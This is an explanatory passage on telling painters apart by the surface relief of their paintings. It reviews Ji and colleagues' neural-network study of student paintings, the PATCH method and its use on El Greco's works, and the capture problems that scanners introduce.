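*Discerning the painter's hand* (Ji, McMaster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether painters can be told apart by the relief of the paint surface alone. Nine art students each painted a water lily three times from the same photograph, with the same paints, brushes and canvas paper. Three art historians and a conservator grouped the paintings by style, and the team kept the four students whose work looked most alike. An optical instrument measured the surface height of a 12 by 15 centimetre area of each painting every 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), with a height repeatability of 0.2 micrometres.

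The team trained an ensemble of 100 networks on one-centimetre patches from two paintings by each student and tested it on the third. It misattributed 28 of 720 patches, an accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten other random choices of test paintings gave comparable results. The method also worked in the broad, single-coloured areas of background that an entropy rule would tend to discard from a photograph.

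Ji and colleagues split each height map into layers, from the finest texture to the coarsest, and trained on one layer at a time to find out which details mattered. The two finest layers each gave more than 80% accuracy. Their features measured about 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, about the width of a single bristle in the students' brushes. A photograph reduced to the 25 pixels per centimetre that Frank and Frank used can't record detail that fine.

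In a further test, the team trained networks on patches from one part of the pictures and tested them on patches from another, to imitate the unfamiliar palette of a disputed painting. They did this with height maps and then with high-resolution photographs by the Cleveland Museum of Art.

| Trained on | Tested on | Height maps | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background | Flower | 60% | 27% |
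| Flower | Dark background | 80% | 43% |

The networks trained on photographs of the background did little better than guessing on the flower. The networks trained on height data also lost accuracy, but far less. This is good evidence that networks generalise to new colours and subjects better from relief than from photographs. The experiment did not test capture conditions, because the camera and the scanner stayed the same throughout.

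*PATCH* (Van Horn, Smith and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to paintings with no reliable training examples. The method trains a network to tell two regions apart and treats failure as a sign that the same painter made both in the same way. Keeping the version of a network that does best on the test patches inflates its accuracy. A network that guessed at random on 108 patches after each of 25 rounds of training would reach about 59% accuracy in its best round, if the rounds were independent. To correct for this, Van Horn and colleagues calculate the distribution of best scores from guessing and require a network to beat it.

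In a test on 25 of the student paintings, which form 300 pairs, the method had an F1 score of 0.889 for pairs by the same artist and 0.991 for pairs by different artists. F1 accounts for both missed and false pairs, and a perfect score is 1. Height data worked better than photographs of the same paintings. Comparing regions within one scan also avoids the mismatch between training and test images, for the same reason that comparing patches within *The Bath of Diana* did. The method shows which regions belong together but does not identify the painter.

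### New capture problems

Scanners have their own equivalents of blur, noise and distortion. Ji and colleagues' instrument could measure heights only within a range of about a centimetre, so they glued each painting to a sheet of plexiglass to keep it flat, which could not be done to an old master. To remove the remaining curvature of the canvas, they subtracted the average height within five millimetres of each point. This also removes real relief much broader than a centimetre, such as a gradual build-up of paint. They then converted heights from 200 micrometres below the local average to 300 above it into shades of grey. A thicker ridge of paint would fall outside that range, much as glare exceeds the range of a camera.

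Resolution can differ between scanners, as it does between photographs. Van Horn and colleagues scanned El Greco's *The Baptism of Christ* where it hangs in Toledo, using a laser scanner that records a point every 100 micrometres. At that spacing, a scan can't capture patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than 0.2 millimetres, the lower end of the range that Ji and colleagues found most useful. A network trained on the 50-micrometre scans of the students' paintings would receive every ridge at half its usual width in pixels. Van Horn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing regions of *The Baptism* only with each other.

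Large paintings also need many scans, because the laser scanner covers squares 48 centimetres wide, which software then joins. *Samson and Delilah* would take at least 20 squares, and its height map at 50 micrometres would have about 1.5 billion points. If neighbouring squares differed slightly in focus or noise, a program that detects changes of painter might wrongly mark one where two scans meet.

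Some measures of relief depend directly on the spacing of the points. Hindustan Times' *How new technology helps catch art criminals* mentions researchers in Valenciennes, France, who scan the texture of paint at high precision and analyse its patterns mathematically. One established way to describe a rough surface is its fractal dimension D, which expresses how quickly the measured area grows as the measuring step ε shrinks:

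A(ε) ∝ ε^(2 − D)

On an ideal surface with D = 2.2, halving the step from 100 to 50 micrometres raises the measured area by 15%. Two scanners with different steps would therefore give different areas for the same painting. Estimating D from how the area changes over several steps avoids that error, but only within the range of steps that both scanners record accurately. A scanner that blurs the finest relief would make the paint seem smoother and lower the estimate of D.

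The condition of the surface matters more when a method measures relief than when it uses a photograph taken under even light. Varnish fills hollows in the paint, while cracks, flattened paint and retouching also change the relief. Van Horn and colleagues left out the areas of *The Baptism* with significant cracking or damage and divided the rest into 55 regions, which their comparisons sorted into four groups. Three of the groups overlapped heavily. The fourth covered Christ's legs and the landscape below, where another artist is known to have altered the painting after its delivery. The researchers take the overlap as a sign that El Greco may have painted more of the picture than scholars had thought.

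Van Horn and colleagues ran the same analysis on *Christ on the Cross with Landscape*, which scholars attribute entirely to El Greco, and it still divided the painting into two weakly separated groups. One covers much of Christ's head and torso. Museum files record old retouching on the figure, but Van Horn and colleagues think damage to the canvas is more likely to have caused the difference.
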